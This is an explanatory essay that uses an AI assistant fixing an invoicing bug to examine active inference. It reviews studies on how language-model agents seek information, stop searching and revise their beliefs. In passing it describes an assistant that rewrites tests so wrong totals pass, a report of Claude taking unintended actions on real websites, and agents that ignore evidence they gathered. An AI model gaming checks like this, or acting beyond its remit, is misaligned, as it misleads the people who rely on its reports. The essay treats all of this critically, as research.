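Suppose a shop's invoicing program sometimes charges customers the wrong total, and the owner asks an assistant such as Claude to fix it. The assistant can read files, run commands and edit code through tool calls. Each step of the repair has a rough counterpart in active inference.

### Repairing a program

The assistant opens the program and a list of customer complaints. It writes that a rounding error is the most likely cause, but that the program may be subtracting discounts twice. To check, it runs the program on an order without a discount, and the total is correct. It then suspects the discount code, finds two lines that each subtract the discount, and deletes one. It runs the program's tests, which all pass, and tells the owner that the totals are now correct.

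Say it began 60% confident in the rounding error and 40% in the double discount. A rounding error would spoil the total nine times in ten, while a double discount can't affect an order without one. A right total should therefore lower the probability of a rounding error to

P(rounding | right total) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.13

Dutta and colleagues prove a condition for when a test like this is worth running before a decision:

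R(q) − E[R(q′)] > λ · cost(a)

Here q is the present belief, q′ is the belief after the result, R is the expected loss of the best decision available under a belief, and λ converts the resources the test uses into the same units as the loss. If a wrong repair counts as a loss of 1, editing the rounding code straight away has an expected loss of 0.4. After the test, the assistant would edit the wrong code only if there was a rounding error that the test didn't show, which has a probability of 0.06. So the test is worth running if the resources it uses count as a loss of less than 0.34. By this rule, even a very informative test would be worth nothing if it couldn't change the assistant's choice of repair.

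A real assistant may do none of this arithmetic, and the match with active inference is loose at every step.

| Step | Counterpart | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the program and the complaints | Sensing | The files arrive as tokens, like the assistant's own words |
| Names two possible causes | Belief about a hidden state | The sentence may not reflect the probabilities inside the network |
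| Tries an order without a discount | Information seeking | Programmers often test before editing, so this may be a learned habit |
| Shifts its suspicion to the discount code | Belief revision | Only the context changes, and the new sentence may have no effect on the edit |
| Deletes a line | Action to fulfil a preference | The preference comes from training and the owner's request |
| Runs the tests again | Sensing the result of its own action | It has to attribute the result to its edit and not to some other change |

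The preference is especially hard to identify. The assistant might prefer an observation (the tests pass) or a state of the world (the program charges the right amount). Deleting the extra line achieves both. Rewriting the tests to accept the wrong totals achieves only the first, so an assistant that chose this shortcut would reveal that it preferred the observation.

Such actions can have real effects. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

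### Do language models look for the right information?

Language models can ask informative questions. In Dutta and colleagues' guessing games, which had between 25 and 300 possible items, the models kept narrowing the possibilities but used more questions than the best strategy would have.

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 42 people at a version of Battleship. One player can't see the ships but may ask questions before firing, and a partner who can see them answers. Many models asked less informative questions than people did. Adding explicit Bayesian calculations raised the expected information from a question by up to 0.227 bits, to 94.2% of the achievable maximum.

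*Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) reports that, in planning tasks with incomplete information, an ordinary language model planner succeeded 42% of the time after 310 interaction steps. Explicitly prompting the model to seek information raised this to 82%, so it evidently had much of the necessary ability but didn't use it by default.

Knowing when to stop searching seems to be harder. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents questions to answer with a search tool and a limit of eight actions. In some runs the tool silently failed and returned unrelated paragraphs. The agents recognised these results as useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped in only one of 284 cases,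 although it answered 114 of them correctly when the software made it answer at that point.

An agent might reasonably keep searching if it doesn't know its budget or doesn't know that an unanswered question counts as wrong. When Zhang and colleagues supplied this information, the smaller models did answer, but mostly with their last permitted action. When the budget doubled, these models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth.

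To separate stopping on evidence from stopping by the clock, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions made at the same step:

Δ = P(answer | every result so far useless) − P(answer | latest result useless, an earlier one useful)

A result counts as "useless" here if the agent itself judged it so. An agent that stops because useless results have piled up has a positive Δ, and one that stops based only on elapsed time scores zero. Four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02 without help. With a stopping rule in the prompt, they scored between −0.31 and +0.09. When the surrounding software enforced the rule, so that after five useless results the agent could only answer, the scores rose to between +0.33 and +0.37.

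Of the models tested, only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted to. More capable models may do better, but the experiment didn't include the strongest current ones.

### Noticing without acting

Agents can also gather evidence and then fail to use it. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) had agents answer 18 biology questions from data files, then gave them altered files. Some versions lacked the evidence for the right answer, and others contained evidence for a different one. Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time with no data. Only 41% of cases met all three criteria: the agent answered correctly, reacted when the evidence was removed, and changed its answer when the evidence supported a different one.

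In one question, the agent had to choose the gene that identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. Zhang and Li had deleted the right gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway because it was the only option left.

That may be reasonable. PECAM1 is a marker of these cells, and a biologist might also trust that knowledge over a suspicious file. In active inference, an agent with a very precise prior should change its beliefs little after an odd observation. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names in ten of the tasks, so that agents could rely less on what they already knew, the share of runs in which agents followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could revise their answers, and prior knowledge had probably kept them from doing so more often.

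A much larger study found that agents rarely revised their beliefs. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific fields and analysed the steps in their written records. In 68% of the records, agents ignored evidence they had gathered. In 71% they never updated a belief, and in 26% they revised a belief because a test had refuted it.

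These figures may overstate the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, labelled the steps, and it could label only what the agents wrote down. An agent following a familiar procedure may also have no belief to update, and agents did ignore evidence more often in routine work (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%). The models tested, which also included GPT-4o, are no longer the best available. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an agent that spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates. The agent did make these updates under a protocol that required it to record each change of belief alongside the evidence.

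Language models often contain useful information that they don't act on. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models moving around simple grid worlds and found that the models often represented their situation, and the value of different moves, more reliably than their behaviour reflected. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a simple calculation on a model's activations can show that a task requires a tool even when the model doesn't call one. Using the result to write the opening of the model's reply improved the model's balance of accuracy and cost.

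This gap matters for active inference because, in that theory, an agent uses its beliefs to choose actions. A network could accurately represent a failing tool or a mistaken guess and still not qualify as such an agent if those representations did not influence its actions.

Final checks can fail too. For example, the invoice tests might not include an order with two discounts. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports that agents working on open research problems often took limited checks as evidence that they had met broader requirements, or accepted results despite contrary evidence. Although agents could retry up to five times, every submission was incomplete or fell short of the scientist's standard.

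### The checklist applied to four systems

The table rates four systems on the checklist for agency. The ratings are judgements, not measurements. They apply to each running system as a whole and assume a current leading model if the system contains one.

| Condition | Base model continuing text | Chat assistant | Tool-using assistant | Model driving a robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way boundary | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
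| Predictions conditional on action | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Information seeking | None | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Preferences | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planning depth | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Telling its own acts from events | None | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Stakes | None | None | Weak | Weak |

After the opening text, a base model completing a document receives only its own tokens, so influence across its boundary runs almost entirely one way. A chat assistant's words affect what the user writes next, but only if the user chooses to reply. An assistant with tools can change a file and read it back, and a robot has cameras and motors, so in both cases an observer can easily trace influence in both directions.

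Tools help less with predicting the results of actions, because the network has to make those predictions itself. A base model can predict what an experiment would reveal, as Chinchilla did, but pretraining doesn't teach it to treat the experiment as its own. Further training on its own attempts gives a chat assistant some ability to predict how its answers will fare. Tool-using assistants can often predict what a command will do, but many choose actions without explicitly predicting the result. Models controlling robots can anticipate simple movements but still rely heavily on correcting failed ones.

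A base model that writes a question will usually go on to write the answer itself, which gives it no new information about the world. A chat assistant can ask the user, but Grand and colleagues' results suggest that it may not ask the most useful question. A tool-using assistant can run a well-chosen test, but it may also keep consulting a search tool that has stopped working. A model driving a robot can move the camera for a better look, as GPT-6 Astra did, but its rating is only moderate because there is little evidence on whether such models stop looking at the right time.

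A base model mostly responds to unexpected text by changing its prediction, although the characters it writes can pursue goals for a while. Posttraining gives chat assistants more stable preferences, such as Claude's tendency to make the coin land on the side that led to a harmless task. In the invoice repair, a failed test would probably lead the assistant to try another repair rather than start expecting wrong totals. A model driving a robot likewise tries again after a failed grasp. None of the three gets a strong rating, because a new instruction can replace most of these goals.

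A base model can write a character who plans, but it may avoid long plans because the people in its training data often failed at them. Chat assistants can compare several options in writing before they answer, though they seldom have to look beyond the next reply. Tool-using assistants complete software tasks that would take people many hours. This suggests that they plan, because it's hard to see how a model could rework a large program without considering what each change might break later, although a long task could in principle be a series of short reactions. Planning is less reliable with robots. Astra, for example, left a refrigerator open while concentrating on its next step.

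Base models seem to respond to their own text much as they do to anyone else's. Chat assistants do somewhat better, but even Claude Opus 4.5 accepted most of the arguments that researchers had inserted into its replies. A tool-using assistant can check a record of its edits, or act and see what changes. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and waves a hand to find out which one shows them. Similarly, an assistant can find out which copy of a program is running by making one copy print an odd message and seeing where it appears. A robot can move an arm and watch the picture change. Both ratings are only moderate because these methods work only if the model uses them, which it may not do.

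Generating text doesn't put a base model or a chat assistant at risk. A tool-using assistant could delete notes it depends on or shut down the program that runs it, and a robot could fall down the stairs. Ordinary caution prevents these things, so both weakly meet the conditions for stakes. But people can restore the notes, restart the program, or load the same weights into another robot. Macrine (2026) argues in *Beyond the Engine* that language models have no intrinsic stake in their own survival.

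A robot body makes little difference to these ratings. Kulveit and colleagues adopt a distinction between having a tangible body and being physically situated, which only requires a system to interact with some part of the physical world. Most of the checklist concerns being physically situated, and an assistant that can run commands on a computer meets that requirement because the computer is part of the physical world. A body may still matter a lot for what a model knows about cups or stairs.

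### Three verdicts on tools

Barandiaran and Almendros consider language models extended with tools, memory, planning and self-evaluation, as well as teams of models. They think these extensions add interactional asymmetry but not individuality or norms of the model's own. They would call the invoice repair a "task", their neutral word for something that is an action when a person does it and an operation when a machine does it.

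They also raise the practical concern that errors can build up without a person to catch them, and that an automated cook that gets 98% of a recipe right might still put flour, salt and eggshells in the fridge. At that rate, a job of 50 independent steps would go perfectly only 36% of the time. The concern is weaker for systems that detect and correct their mistakes. In the invoice repair, the assistant's first guess was wrong, but testing it did no harm. The philosophical verdict doesn't depend on reliability, though, because an assistant that never made a mistake would still fail their conditions on individuality and norms.

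Pezzulo and colleagues focus more on where a system's knowledge comes from. In *Grounded world models*, they observe that developers may follow passive pretraining with a more interactive but typically much shorter stage. They take grounding to require continuous, open-ended experience, so a short period of practice would leave most of what a model knows ungrounded. They don't claim that this must always happen, and they leave open whether developers can add social abilities late or have to build them in from the start.

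The invoice repair suggests that different parts of a model's knowledge can be judged separately. If the model practised on working programs during training, it has tested some of its knowledge of code by acting. Its knowledge of how an overcharged customer feels probably came from text. Adding a terminal improves the model's connection with programs but does little to connect it with customers.

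Kulveit and colleagues treat tools as another step along a scale. They count web search and in-context learning as minimal ways of closing the loop between action and perception. What the assistant learns about the discount code affects its next edit but doesn't change the weights.

The ratings fit this gradual view fairly well on every condition except stakes, where tools make almost no difference. That exception is decisive only for someone who thinks, as Barandiaran and Almendros do, that an agent must sustain itself. Experiments could settle much of the disagreement between the other two positions, for example by comparing models given some practice early in training with models given the same practice late. No such experiment would change Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict, because they don't base it on performance.

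### Character, model or whole system?

No single part of the invoice assistant meets all the conditions that the system meets. The network supplies the predictions, the software runs commands and returns their results, and the context stores the current guess. The owner supplied the immediate goal.

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the ability to stop on the evidence belonged to the system of network and software, not to the network itself. Without an enforced rule, Qwen3-8B answered after five useless results on only 1 of 292 questions. With the rule enforced, the same weights stopped at the right point. The network had been detecting the useless results all along, and the software made the system stop in response to them.

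Ríos-García and colleagues seem to find the opposite. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of surrounding software for only 1.5%. But they compared just two common designs, and neither forced the agent to act on its evidence, so the analysis doesn't show how much difference a design that did would make.

The character can't be the whole agent either, since it can't open a file without the software. But the character helps explain the system's choices. If the owner told the assistant to play a careless contractor, the same network with the same tools might skip the test and edit the rounding code. So the best candidate for the agent is the whole system, and describing the character is often the easiest way to predict what that system will do.

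The system's boundary is less clear. The owner wanted correct totals, and the assistant chose which line to delete, so they produced the specific intention together. Barandiaran and Almendros coin "midtended" for this sort of joint agency, which they consider closer to forming an intention than to using a tool.

### Putting a controller around the model

If the software can turn a model's judgements into actions, engineers could use active inference to decide how it does so. In several designs, a separate controller tracks beliefs and chooses actions, while the language model handles the text.

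Prakki (2024) built an active inference controller for a research assistant in *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems*. The controller can switch between 33 combinations of prompts and 11 search states, and it looks two steps ahead. A language model grades the results from 0 to 10 for qualities such as accuracy and relevance, and the controller learns from these grades which choices work. It started with no information about which prompts were good, favoured searches early, and tested prompts more later, as expected if it was reducing its uncertainty before exploiting what it had learned.

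Prakki set the preferences by hand and reported no comparison with a simpler way of choosing prompts. The experiment therefore shows that such a controller can run, but not that it improves the research. The controller also depends on the grading model. If that model gives confident answers higher scores, the controller will learn to choose prompts that produce them.

Dutta and colleagues report a comparison in a more limited setting. A user wants a product description but hasn't specified its tone, length or format. A controller keeps a probability for each option, chooses which questions to ask, and then has a language model write the text. Without any questions, 4.2% of descriptions passed an automatic check. With at most two questions, 37.5% passed, and average token use rose from about 112 to 219. The check ignored tone, so a question about tone could provide just as much information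 without helping the description pass. The simulated users always told the truth, which makes the controller's job much easier than it would be with real customers.

Other systems rely more on the language model itself. *Align While Search* (2025) has a model estimate where an object is likely to be and update the estimate as it looks around a room. Its uncertainty sometimes rose when it considered new places, then fell sharply once the evidence pointed to the cabinets. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a language model to imitate an agent that runs a Bayesian calculation at every turn, so that the model doesn't have to run one itself. The skill didn't carry over to a task left out of training, so it looks more like a set of learned habits than a general method of inquiry.

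*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design. The agent would store its beliefs and preferences as ordinary sentences, so that people could read and correct them. The language model would compare plans by reasoning in words about their expected free energy, and people's values would sit at the top of a hierarchy of agents. Wen calls the work conceptual and has only planned tests, on a set of visual puzzles.

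Zhang and colleagues' results show a risk in this design. Their models stated accurate judgements and were given a clear stopping rule in words, yet mostly failed to act accordingly. A readable preference helps oversight only if it controls what the agent does, which may require software to enforce it.

In *The Missing Reward* (2025), Wen proposes using a language model as the world model and expected free energy as the decision rule. The example is a laboratory assistant that sees a solution turn yellow, a sign of acid. Measuring the acidity and correcting it slowly scores 0.2, asking a person scores 0.4, and adding a strong base immediately scores 0.6. The assistant chooses the option with the lowest score, so it measures first. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a working system.

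Wen argues that engineers wouldn't need to write a new reward for every hazard such an assistant might face. But someone would still have to write "avoid spills" into its preferences and decide how much a spill matters compared with a delay. With slightly different numbers, the assistant would have asked a person before acting.

Macrine wants the goals to come from the machine itself. In her proposed design, a "Driver" generates goals from what the system needs to maintain itself, an "Engine" makes predictions, and an "Interface" senses and acts. Language models with tools already provide versions of the Engine and the Interface. Macrine offers four possible ways to build the Driver. Prakki's controller fills that role with a table of numbers typed in by a programmer.
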